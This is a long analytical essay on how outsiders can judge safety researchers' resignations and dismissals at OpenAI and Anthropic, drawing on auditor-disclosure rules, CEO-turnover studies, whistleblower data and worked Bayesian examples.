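He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives voice fears privately that they soften for the press. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". His most serious charge was that neither company was acting responsibly. He suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

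Two safety leaders at Anthropic soon supported his claim about what insiders believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Gold and colleagues reported the figure as under 10%, which reverses his meaning.) Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both are good sources on what people at Anthropic think, but people who lead safety work are probably more worried than the average employee, and neither can speak for OpenAI.

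They did not endorse everything Coxon wrote. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, but was trying its best. An outsider could take that as an admission of recklessness or as an honest description of a hard problem. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his charge of irresponsibility was based on its decision to keep racing. Whether that decision is irresponsible depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, and Coxon was in no better position to know that than anyone else.

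Anthropic did not dispute Coxon's account of why he left. Gold and colleagues report that it first referred CNN to a follow-up post in which Hubinger explained that present AI had little chance of gaining dangerous power. A spokesperson later said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also said it supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases. Anthropic could say all this without discussing Coxon's conduct or opening his personnel file, whereas much of the argument after a dismissal is about the person dismissed.

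Coxon and Paddo agreed much more about the danger than about what to do. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown, Coxon called it "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. Paddo was less impressed, noting that Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Anthropic's willingness to send reporters to Hubinger is also evidence of how the lab treats staff who voice alarm, but only slight evidence, because the company's leaders had been saying similar things for years. Its treatment of an employee who publicly accused it of breaking its own safety policy would be stronger evidence.

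### Leike, Hitzig and Sharma

The resignation that attracted the most attention was not the easiest to check. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's drew 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't help an outsider decide whether a warning is true.

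Leike was more specific than Coxon. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team needed compute, or computing power, to run experiments on large models. When he posted this, critics could still lose their vested equity under OpenAI's exit terms, so speaking out may have been a costly signal too.

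Outsiders could compare his complaint about compute with a public promise. In July 2023, OpenAI had said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling superintelligence. Days after Leike's post, *Fortune* reported that the superalignment team had never come close to receiving that share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. The magazine cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

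That support is substantial but has two weaknesses. The sources were unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were independent of Leike or were his close colleagues repeating a shared grievance. The promise was also vague. OpenAI had not explained whether the computing power would arrive evenly or mostly towards the end, so after only ten months of the four years it could have argued that it was not yet late. But it broke up the team that month, so the team could never receive the rest. OpenAI could settle how much the team received by publishing its allocation records for those ten months.

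Leike's broader claim about shiny products is harder to test, because a company can launch products quickly and still spend heavily on safety, and people will disagree about the right balance. The shortage of computing power supports his view but doesn't prove it.

Hitzig objected to OpenAI's public decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs believing it had no hidden agenda, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. She did not claim that advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company would have a strong financial reason to loosen the rules.

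Outsiders can check Hitzig's prediction without trusting her, by comparing OpenAI's advertising rules from February 2026 with later versions. If the company weakened them, her prediction was right, though that wouldn't prove that OpenAI was insincere when it wrote the first set. Her time inside the company makes her judgement of how it responds to financial pressure somewhat more credible, but the argument would be almost as good coming from an economist who had never worked there.

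Sharma's letter contained much less that could be checked, because he named no decision, product or broken promise. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises, and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is" to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic. He also wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company, including work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and that he planned to move back to Britain and study poetry.

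The line about values could be a hint that Anthropic had cut corners on something serious, or a remark about the ordinary compromises of working in a fast-growing company. Readers can't tell which from the letter. He may have been vague because he was bound by confidentiality, or because he had no particular incident in mind. Although his resignation is good evidence that a well-informed person no longer wanted to work at Anthropic, readers can infer little from it about what the company did.

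### Mixed reasons and new jobs

People who resign can have mixed motives, just as managers can when they fire someone. Suppose Dana resigns instead of waiting to be fired. She is angry about the skipped test, but a colleague has also just been promoted over her, and her partner has taken a job in another city. Her farewell post mentions only the test. Everything in it is true, and she may sincerely believe she left because of the test, yet she might have stayed if she had been promoted. She is also writing for future employers and former friends, so she has an incentive to leave out motives that would make her look petty.

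A researcher's next job can give an outsider grounds both to believe and to doubt the stated reason for resigning. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. That fits his complaint, since he continued similar research at a company he evidently expected to support it better. But the move also gave him a professional and probably a financial interest in a direct competitor, so he would have had some reason to criticise OpenAI's safety work even if it had been adequate. The evidence for his claim about computing power therefore matters more than his choice of employer.

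A group of OpenAI employees resigned and founded Anthropic in 2021, arguing that they could develop AI more responsibly. Their willingness to start again suggested conviction. But founders also gain control and a large ownership stake, so leaving to start a rival is weaker evidence of conviction than leaving with no prospect of a reward.

Resignations without a public explanation are hard to interpret, because some people leave out of alarm and others for personal reasons. For years, OpenAI's exit agreements also kept many former employees from criticising the company. A count of public resignations over safety will therefore miss anyone who left over safety concerns without saying so.

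It will also miss the people who stay. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By September the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to Gold and colleagues, and the great majority of signers did not resign over the issue. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's view of the danger but still works at Anthropic. They seem to differ mainly on whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it, so Coxon's exit isn't proof that he saw something his colleagues missed.

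### A view of one lab or of AI in general

Some researchers would have left any lab that was building very powerful systems. Their resignations reveal what they think of the technology and almost nothing about their employer. If the stated reason would apply equally to the lab's competitors, the resignation is probably of this kind.

Much of what Coxon wrote would apply to other AI labs too. He named two companies, but his concern was mostly about where AI is heading, since he does not consider today's systems a threat to civilisation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Gizmodo noted that he also acknowledged he was not revealing secrets. His comparison of the two workforces does distinguish one lab from the other, and few people have worked on pretraining at both. But he had worked at Anthropic for a few months at most, compared with well over two years at OpenAI.

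Leike's complaint about computing power applied only to OpenAI, because no other company had made that promise. Hitzig's complaint was also specific to OpenAI, though any lab that sells advertising may eventually face the same temptation. Sharma's letter could have come from someone leaving almost any ambitious organisation.

### Does it matter that the company never accused them?

Some people consider a resignation weaker evidence than a dismissal because the person who resigned was never tested. If Dana raises the skipped test once and then quits, nobody learns what the lab would have done if she had kept pressing. A researcher who stays, keeps objecting and is fired for it has shown they would risk punishment and has forced the managers to respond.

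This is a reasonable point about how a lab treats critics. It applies well to Coxon, who has not publicly described making a formal complaint that Anthropic ignored, but poorly to Leike, who by his own account argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before he left. OpenAI's refusal of the requests for computing power gave some evidence of how it treats critics. Being fired also doesn't make a researcher's warning more accurate, since Dana's managers could fire her for a memo that was wrong about the test.

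The opposite view is that resignations are stronger evidence, because no accusation of misconduct casts doubt on the account. Readers of Leike's posts could go straight to asking whether his team got its computing power, while readers of the letter from OpenAI's three fired researchers first had to ask whether the three had mishandled information.

A resignation is easier to assess when the company has made no accusation, but the lack of one doesn't prove good conduct. A researcher may resign to avoid the outcome of an investigation, and the company may be glad to drop the matter. Even a blameless person can give a mistaken or one-sided account. Neither company had publicly accused Leike or Sharma of anything, but Leike's claim about computing power is more credible than Sharma's remark about values because it could be compared with a promise OpenAI had made, and other people described the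 shortfall.

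## What do studies of auditors, executives and whistleblowers show?

AI labs have publicly fired too few safety researchers for anyone to calculate how often such firings are justified. But researchers in accounting, finance and labour economics have had hundreds or thousands of departures to study. American law also requires a company to disclose whether its auditor resigned or was dismissed.

### The disclosure rule for auditors

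An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's financial statements. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must file a public notice within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2023), Item 304 of Regulation S-K requires the company to say whether it fired the auditor or the auditor resigned or declined to stand again, and on what date. The company must also say whether the auditor had qualified or rejected its accounts in the past two financial years, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change. It must disclose any disagreements with the auditor during those two years and, under guidance from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, any since then up to the day the auditor leaves.

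Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, another law firm's guide, tells companies to write that an auditor "resigned", "was dismissed" or "declined to stand for reelection". It warns them against "parted ways", the phrase OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both used about people they had fired. A company with no disagreements to report must say so. It must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly.

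If a similar rule covered AI researchers, Dana's lab would have to announce within days that it had dismissed her and that they had disagreed about a skipped safety test. She could contradict the lab in a letter attached to the same notice. Outsiders would learn about the disagreement without a leak, but they might still not know why she was dismissed, because Item 304 doesn't require companies to give their reason for changing auditors.

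No such rule applies to researchers, even at a lab that lists its shares.

### Why an auditor's resignation can be the worse sign

A company may dismiss its auditor for a harmless reason, such as finding a cheaper one. An auditor that resigns gives up a paying client whose books it has seen, possibly because it fears a lawsuit if the accounts turn out to be false. Accounting researchers therefore generally consider a resignation the worse sign.

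Share prices give this view some support. *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations* (Wells and Loudder, 1997) found that clients' shares fell when their auditors resigned. *Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) also found a fall, and its size varied with the client's risk of being sued. In Shu's study, auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal exposure had grown or when client and auditor had become a poor match. The mismatch seemed to come mostly from changes at the auditor, and a resignation caused by such changes is not bad news about the client.

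Investors may care more about the explanation for an auditor's resignation than about the resignation itself. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* examined 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. About a quarter came with a disclosed disagreement over accounting or internal controls, and those clients' shares fell by more than market movements would account for. It found no effect on share prices for the other three quarters, which came without an explanation.

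A larger study, *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events*, covered 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996. In 118 of them, the company disclosed a "reportable event", such as the auditor warning that it could no longer rely on what managers said. Those companies' shares fell 2.75% more than expected over three days and 5.53% over seven. The result held after accounting for resignations and disagreements disclosed at the same time.

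Studies of a few days' trading may miss part of the reaction, though. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that share prices fell from 60 days before the announcement until at least 30 days after it. The early fall suggests that investors often knew something was wrong before the auditor left. *Auditor resignation and risk factors* (2015) found that in the three years after a resignation, former clients were more likely to face class-action lawsuits, have weak internal controls and lose their stock exchange listing.

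Even with a disclosure rule, the label "resignation" or "dismissal" can be inaccurate. *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience* (Scholz, 2003) compared auditor resignations and dismissals in the computer industry between 1988 and 1995. The two groups looked similar, which suggests that some of the dismissals were in effect resignations. A client that knows its auditor is about to resign has an obvious reason to dismiss it first.

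A company can also dismiss an auditor for doing its job. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), a draft of an article published in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client by the end of that year or soon after. When someone else exposed the fraud, 14% to 15% of auditors lost the client, and the usual rate among large companies was 5%. When an auditor exposed a fraud and then left, the client had initiated the change in 91% of cases. The number of auditors that exposed a fraud is small, because they exposed only about a tenth of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management.

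Like an auditor, an AI researcher sees things that outsiders can't and gives up income by resigning. The finding about unexplained resignations probably applies to researchers too. Outsiders could investigate Leike's complaint about computing power, but not Sharma's general remarks. Fear of lawsuits, however, is unlikely to explain a researcher's resignation. An auditor can be sued over the client accounts it puts its name to, whereas a researcher who stays at a reckless lab usually faces no comparable risk. An auditor also has other clients, so it can drop one more easily than most researchers can leave their only job.

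### Chief executives who were pushed out

Companies don't have to reveal the true reason a chief executive left, and both the board and the executive usually prefer the exit to look voluntary. Researchers therefore sort these exits using public clues. The most widely used method comes from a 1997 paper by Robert Parrino, and Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, describe how they applied it:

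1. They label an exit forced if the press reports that the company fired or ousted the chief executive, or that he left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. They also label an exit forced if the executive was under 60 and the stated reason was not death, poor health or another job, or if he retired with less than six months' notice.
3. They change a label from the second step back to voluntary if the press convincingly gives a personal or business reason unrelated to the company, or if the executive stays on as chairman.

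Earlier studies using this and similar methods classified 13% to 21% of exits as forced. Jenter and Lewellen suspected that poor results had caused many of the others. They studied 2,727 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1993 and 2011, and asked how many were "performance-induced", meaning that they would not have happened if the company had done well.

To estimate the number, they assumed that when a company's shares had done extremely well, the chief executive left for unrelated reasons, such as age. The departure rate at those companies is then a background rate that applies everywhere, and any excess at weaker companies is due to performance:

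performance-induced rate = (departure rate − background rate) ÷ (1 − background rate)

In the best-performing tenth of cases, 7.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 18.7% in the worst tenth. The formula puts performance-induced departures in the worst tenth at (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077), or about 12% of chief executives a year. Dividing by 1 − 0.077 allows for executives who would have left that year anyway. Averaged over all companies, performance-induced departures were 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-induced departures even at very successful companies, put the share at 55%.

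The supposedly voluntary exits help explain the gap. They were about twice as common among the worst performers as among the best (13.7% a year against 6.8%), and retirements unrelated to performance should not depend on the share price. Jenter and Lewellen also cite research that used private board minutes to identify firings that nobody could have identified from public information.

Some executives leave after bad results without being pushed, so the estimate is not a count of secret firings. It also isn't directly comparable with the figure in exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, which gives each exit a "Push-out Score" and classifies about a third of exits from 2017 to 2025 as forced.

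When an AI lab and a departing employee both prefer to call an exit "voluntary", the label is weak evidence that it was. Parrino's method would work badly on AI researchers. Nearly all of them are under 60, so any researcher who left without a stated reason or a new job would probably count as fired. Leike would probably count as fired too, because the press reported that he left over policy differences. Treating a departure over policy differences as a firing makes sense for a chief executive who loses an argument with the board, but a researcher who loses an argument with managers can often stay.

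Jenter and Lewellen's comparison of rates would be more useful. Suppose a lab loses 10% of the researchers who never raise a formal concern each year, and 25% of the researchers who raise one. The same formula gives (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), so about 17% of the researchers who complain leave each year for some reason connected with complaining. This figure would not separate those who were fired from those who resigned in disgust, and people who complain may also have been unhappier from the start. Outsiders can't make this rough estimate because labs don't publish how many researchers raise concerns or how many of those leave.

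Jenter and Lewellen also looked at companies caught in misconduct such as false accounting. Performance-induced departures rose from about 6% to 16% a year, but misconduct made no significant difference when the company was doing extremely well. Boards seem willing to forgive a scandal under a successful chief executive. Managers at a lab might similarly overlook a copied document if the researcher is popular, but fire a researcher they already wanted to lose for the same thing. The analogy is loose, though, because the executives had not always committed the misconduct themselves.

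### What a layoff tells the next employer

A departure can also be evidence about the person who left. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) examines how other employers treat people who have lost their jobs. In economics, a "lemon" is a poor-quality product whose faults only the seller knows.

In their model, a company learns how productive its employees are, but other companies see only whom it keeps. They take being kept as a sign of quality and offer those people more money. The company must match the offers, so it would lose money on its least productive employees and lays them off. It can't keep them on lower pay, because it would then pay its best people the lower wage too, and competitors who expected this would bid for anyone it kept. Other employers conclude that the people it laid off were below average and offer them less. When a whole plant closes, the company hasn't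 chosen whom to lay off, so other employers have no reason to draw this conclusion.

Gibbons and Katz tested the idea on 3,427 men in American surveys from 1984 and 1986 who had lost a job and found another. Among the 1,179 white-collar workers, those who had been laid off took a pay cut 5.5 percentage points larger than similar men whose plant had closed, though the two groups had earned about the same before. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it was larger among men who had spent at least two years in the old job, whose employers had had more time to judge them. Blue-collar workers showed no significant difference, as the model predicts, since union rules often decided who was laid off.

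Laid-off workers in general also spent about 25% longer out of work than those whose plant had closed, though Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of this to stigma. *Layoffs, Lemons, Race, and Gender* (Hu and Taber, 2005) found that only white men took a larger pay cut after a layoff than after a plant closing. The other three groups in the study lost more pay after a plant closing.

If other employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a layoff, they can presumably infer something about the person from a dismissal, which is more selective. A firing is therefore evidence about the person as well as the lab. Dana's managers wanted her gone because of something they knew about her, which may have been carelessness with documents or a habit of writing awkward memos.

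The size of the effect Gibbons and Katz found doesn't apply to AI researchers fired for misconduct. Gibbons and Katz did not study misconduct firings, and AI researchers publish papers and have friends at other labs, so a new employer can judge their ability without relying on the old employer's decision. Pavel Izmailov got research jobs at two more AI companies after OpenAI fired him. Those hires suggest that both companies thought he was capable, but can't show whether he leaked anything.

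### How often whistleblowers are punished

Dyck and colleagues also found 27 cases in which an employee exposed fraud. The employee's name was public in 17 of them. Of these named employees, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties as a result.

This figure comes from 17 employees' own accounts. These employees are also unusual, because the sample includes only cases that led to shareholder lawsuits that courts did not dismiss and that, with few exceptions, settled for at least $3 million. It therefore excludes employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem and those whose suspicions were wrong.

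It can also be hard to tell whether the complaint or the dismissal came first. In 29% of the cases with a known whistleblower, the whistleblower also filed a wrongful dismissal suit. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired these people for complaining internally or whether they had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. A similar doubt can arise at an AI lab if a researcher first describes a concern after leaving. A dated memo such as Dana's would remove that doubt.

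*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers a much larger group, 897 employees who complained inside their company and later sued under the False Claims Act. That law lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep part of any money recovered. In their lawsuits, 37% said the company had fired them, 7% said they had quit, and about 20% reported no retaliation. The company had ignored the complaint in 60% of cases and investigated in only 6%. These are also the whistleblowers' own claims, and people whose employers responded well had less reason to sue.

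Far fewer people win when they bring a retaliation complaint. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected financial fraud, and the Labor Department's workplace safety agency investigates their complaints. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* reviewed more than 700 decisions from the law's early years. According to the D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, employees had filed 470 complaints by July 2005, and 361 of them had reached a decision at the first stage. Employees won 3.6% of those decisions, or about 13, and 6.5% of the appeals.

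The rate later fell. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained figures showing that between 2002 and May 2011 the agency upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211, a success rate of 1.7%.

### Why these numbers don't give a base rate for retaliation

None of these studies measured the share of all fired employees who were fired in retaliation, which is the base rate someone reading about a firing at an AI lab would want to know. Their percentages vary so much partly because the researchers counted different groups of people.

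| Source | People or cases counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed an alleged fraud | 82% said they were fired, forced out or given different duties |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who complained internally and later sued | 37% said they were fired |
| A 2011 national survey reported by the CFA Institute | US workers who reported wrongdoing | 22% said they suffered retaliation |
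| Moberly | 361 first-stage decisions on complaints | 3.6% won |
| Center for Public Integrity | 1,232 complaints upheld or dismissed | 1.7% won |

The 82% figure describes what happened to whistleblowers, so it doesn't give the base rate, which is the share of firings that are retaliation for whistleblowing. Suppose 25 people in an industry expose wrongdoing in one year and their employers fire 20 of them for it, or 80%. If the industry fires 1,000 people that year, retaliation explains 2% of the firings, but if it fires only 40, retaliation explains half. The 80% is the same in both cases, so an outsider who knows only that figure can't tell which is closer to the truth.

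The low success rates are no better as a base rate, because a success rate of 1.7% doesn't mean that the other 98.3% of employers acted properly. Moberly found that officials interpreted the law strictly, so an employee could suffer retaliation and still lose because the complaint fell outside the statute. A company may also settle a strong complaint before anyone rules on it. Many people who suffer retaliation never file, and some who file were fired for good reason.

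Safety researchers at AI labs are harder still to compare with other workers, because finding problems is their job. Few accountants ever report a fraud, so a firing soon after a report is striking. Most safety researchers have probably objected to something in the past year, so even a lab that fired one at random would probably fire someone who had raised a concern.

Small numbers make this worse. Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers, 40 of whom have raised concerns, and fires three. Even if the concerns played no part and the firings were unconnected, there would be about a 29% chance that all three had raised concerns. A news report that the lab had fired three researchers, all of whom had raised concerns, would be accurate but weak evidence that the concerns led to the firings.

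A lab could provide much better evidence by publishing how many researchers raised formal concerns, how many of them and how many other researchers it dismissed, and how it punished similar breaches in each group. The study of auditors made a roughly similar comparison. One lab's yearly figures would still be too small to rely on, so several labs would need to count in the same way for years.

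## How should an outsider weigh a dismissal against a resignation?

Someone who hears that a lab has fired a safety researcher, and knows little else, can still estimate how far the news should change their mind. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, reduces this to one multiplication:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance that a lab punishes dissent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the news is if the lab punishes dissent than if it doesn't. If the news is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however alarming the news sounds.

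The numbers in the following example are invented because nobody knows how often AI labs retaliate.

### One firing

Suppose one lab in five punishes dissent. Each year a punishing lab fires 3 of every 100 safety researchers, 2 for dissent and 1 for misconduct. A tolerant lab fires 1 in 100, always for misconduct. An outsider learns that a lab has fired Dana, a safety researcher, but doesn't know which kind of lab it is.

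Her firing is three times as likely at a lab that punishes dissent as at one that doesn't. It therefore raises the odds that her lab punishes dissent from 1:4 to 3:4, or from a 20% chance to 43%.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 safety researchers, 200 work at punishing labs, which fire 6 of them, and 800 work at tolerant labs, which fire 8. Of the 14 people fired, 6 (43%) worked at punishing labs, but only 4 were fired for dissent, so the chance that Dana's firing was retaliation is 29%. The outsider should think considerably worse of the lab but still believe that it probably fired her for misconduct.

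The lab then denies retaliating. Suppose 95 of 100 labs that had retaliated would deny it, and 98 of 100 that hadn't would too. The denial lowers the probability that the lab retaliated from 29% to 28%.

Next, a message comes out showing that one of Dana's managers asked security to "find something" on her a week before anyone knew about the laptop. Suppose such a message is eight times as likely if the firing was retaliation as if it wasn't. The odds of retaliation were 4 to 10 and are now 32 to 10, a probability of about 76%. The chance that the lab punishes dissent also rises, to 81%.

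If the lab instead proved that it fired Dana only for the copying, the chance that it punishes dissent would only fall back to 20%. In this example, both kinds of lab fire people for misconduct equally often, so a justified firing doesn't help tell them apart.

### One resignation

Now suppose Dana resigns in protest over safety. Each year 6 in 100 safety researchers do this at a punishing lab, and 2 in 100 at a tolerant one. Her resignation is three times as likely at a punishing lab, so it also raises the probability that her lab is punishing from 20% to 43%. Protest resignations are twice as common as firings in this example, but only the ratio between the rates at the two labs affects the result.

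A dismissal and a resignation deserve equal weight as evidence about a lab if each is the same number of times more likely at a bad lab than at a good one. An outsider can ask how much less likely a particular departure would have been at a better lab. Researchers who object to the whole industry might resign at a rate of 10 in 100 at bad labs and 9 in 100 at good ones, so one such resignation would raise the estimated chance that the lab is bad only from 20% to 22%. The ratio between the two rates can be much higher for resignations over a complaint about one lab, such as Jan Leike's over computing power.

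### How the result depends on the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance the lab punishes dissent, after one firing | Chance the firing was retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 43% | 29% |
| Only 5% of labs punish dissent | 14% | 9% |
| Half of labs punish dissent | 75% | 50% |
| Both kinds of lab fire 3 in 100 for misconduct | 29% | 12% |
| Punishing labs fire 10 in 100 for dissent | 73% | 67% |
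| Tolerant labs also fire 1 in 1,000 for dissent | 41% | 32% |

The starting estimate matters a lot. Two people who start at 5% and 50% can both reason correctly from the same firing and still disagree about whether it was retaliation. This probably explains much of the argument on social media when a lab fires someone. The fourth row matters for labs that have just tightened security. If they start firing more people for mishandling documents, each firing becomes weaker evidence of anything else.

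The last row allows for a manager with a grudge at a lab that otherwise welcomes criticism. This slightly raises the chance of retaliation and lowers the chance that the lab punishes dissent.

### Three people fired together

If a lab fires three safety researchers, an outsider can multiply the odds that the lab punishes dissent by 3 for each firing only if the firings were independent, for example because different managers fired the three in different years for unrelated reasons. The odds would then rise from 1:4 to 27:4, which is a probability of 87%.

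When one investigation leads to all three firings, the second and third add little evidence about the lab. Once security staff start searching phones and accounts, they are likely to find several breaches at either kind of lab. If the two extra firings were no more likely at a punishing lab, the estimate would stay at 43%. If each were 1.2 times as likely there, it would rise to 52%. OpenAI's dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang should therefore count as roughly one event when judging the lab, even though the three may have been fired for different reasons.

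### Signs that should change the estimate

Most of what people say after a firing is, like the lab's denial, something they would probably have said anyway. The table lists more useful signs.

| Sign | Retaliation becomes more likely if | Retaliation becomes less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, checkable claims | The researcher gives dates, names and records that hold up | The company names the rule and the breach, and these hold up |
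| Consistency over time | The company's reason changes | The researcher's account changes |
| Statements against the speaker's interest | The company admits that the concern played a part | The researcher admits a serious breach |
| Third-party confirmation | Someone with no stake supports the researcher | Someone with no stake supports the company |
| Treatment of others | Colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs | The company fired people who did the same thing and had never complained |
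| Outside review | The company refuses to let anyone independent see the file | An independent reviewer sees the file and supports the company |

A serious admission makes the rest of a researcher's account less credible, but a minor one makes it more credible, as when Leopold Aschenbrenner admitted a memory lapse.

In a post quoted by Huo, Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he was dismissed for too much contact with outside safety groups. This is his report of what OpenAI said, not an inference, so anyone else on the call could contradict it. He took the remark to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. That is slightly more specific than its earlier "pattern of misconduct", but OpenAI gave no rule or date, so outsiders can't check it.

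Reports differ somewhat on what information was at issue. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites an early Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Later coverage focused on the design of the Astra model and an executive's email. A reporter may have used "infrastructure" loosely, or OpenAI may also have been investigating something else. The company said none of this on the record, so the discrepancy is only slight evidence that its reasons changed.

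METR, the evaluator that Korbak dealt with, received his messages, so it could confirm or contradict part of his story. Huo reported that METR declined to comment on the firings. METR relies on OpenAI for access to models and records, so it would have reason to stay out of the dispute whichever side was right.

In 2024, after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, thezvi argued that if a search of all Aschenbrenner's communications found nothing worse than a document with the confidential details removed, he had been more careful than the typical employee at an AI lab. Most of his colleagues would then have failed the same search, so the document can't explain why OpenAI fired him rather than them. This is a good argument if thezvi is right about typical employees, but he was guessing, and he had only Aschenbrenner's description of what the search found.

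As a test, Balesni also invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't, because the firings were "pretextual". Outsiders could learn very little from OpenAI's silence, since almost any company's lawyers would advise against such a letter. They could learn more if OpenAI refused to let an independent lawyer read the file in confidence, because it would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

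OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face incident for six days, and Sam Altman said on 12 September that it would expand such access. By 19 November, Zvi (2026) was preparing a post on the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators" (*AI #195*). This is some evidence against the three researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissals to shut evaluators out, but it has little bearing on why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, because people who test models don't normally see personnel files.

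California's attorney general may be able to see more. Nolan reported that the attorney general had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. His staff could ask about the firings if they thought the firings were relevant. OpenAI would deserve little credit for complying, though, since a subpoena is a legal demand.

An outsider who uses several of these signs should check that they are independent, because ten articles that repeat one unnamed source provide about as much evidence as one.

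### Is firing a safety researcher strong evidence against a lab?

Texas congressman Greg Casar responded to the first reports of the OpenAI dismissals by writing, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers." He asked what the company was hiding and promised to demand answers. The three dismissed employees had not yet given their side.

The example partly supports Casar. One firing more than doubles the chance that the lab punishes dissent. But his post was about these particular firings, and in the example the chance of retaliation is 29% before any details emerge. To think retaliation more likely than not, he would have to have started with a worse opinion of OpenAI than the example assumes, or believed that tolerant labs hardly ever fire safety staff. Still, a 29% chance that a company is firing people for raising safety concerns is a good enough reason to demand information, as he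 did.

Fear of bad publicity should make firings of safety researchers rarer at both tolerant and punishing labs. People who share Casar's view can argue that a tolerant lab would therefore let a minor breach go with a warning, which would make a firing a worse sign than the example assumes. But a punishing lab can also avoid a firing by moving a critic to a dull project until she resigns, and it isn't clear at which kind of lab the fear has more effect.

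Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote that he had no firm opinion because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom, Nolan reported. He doubted that the law should protect disclosures to private safety groups, but pointed out that the legal question doesn't settle whether the firings were fair.

His caution about the firings fits the example well, since 29% is too low to condemn the lab and too high to clear it. But an outsider can withhold judgement on a particular firing and still change their estimate of the lab. If they wait for the full facts before changing any opinion, they may wait forever, because in most of these disputes the full facts never come out.

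### Should outsiders discount what a fired researcher says?

Fired researchers have reputations to repair and sometimes lawsuits to win. They may also be angry, and few people readily accept that they deserved to lose their job. A sceptic can reasonably say that even a researcher who really was fired for leaking would call it retaliation.

In the example, this objection doesn't affect the 43% or the 29%, because neither depends on anything Dana said. Someone who ignores her should still put the chance of retaliation at 29%. Suppose she says only that the lab fired her for the memo. If 90% of people fired for dissent would say this, and 60% of people fired for misconduct would too, her statement is 1.5 times as likely if she was fired for dissent as if she was fired for misconduct. That raises the chance of retaliation from 29% to 38%.

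Sceptics are right to give little weight to a fired researcher's unsupported claim about motive, but they should give more to claims about records, such as Wang's about her request to the IT department, because someone could disprove them. The same standard applies to the company, which also has a reputation to protect.

thezvi quotes a related argument that Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, made in June 2024 against that month's "right to warn" letter. Achiam wrote that lab leaders had long supported employees who publicly voiced worries about AI, with "just one red line: don't break trust". Staff were not to share confidential information, he argued, because leaks from a leading lab could be dangerous.

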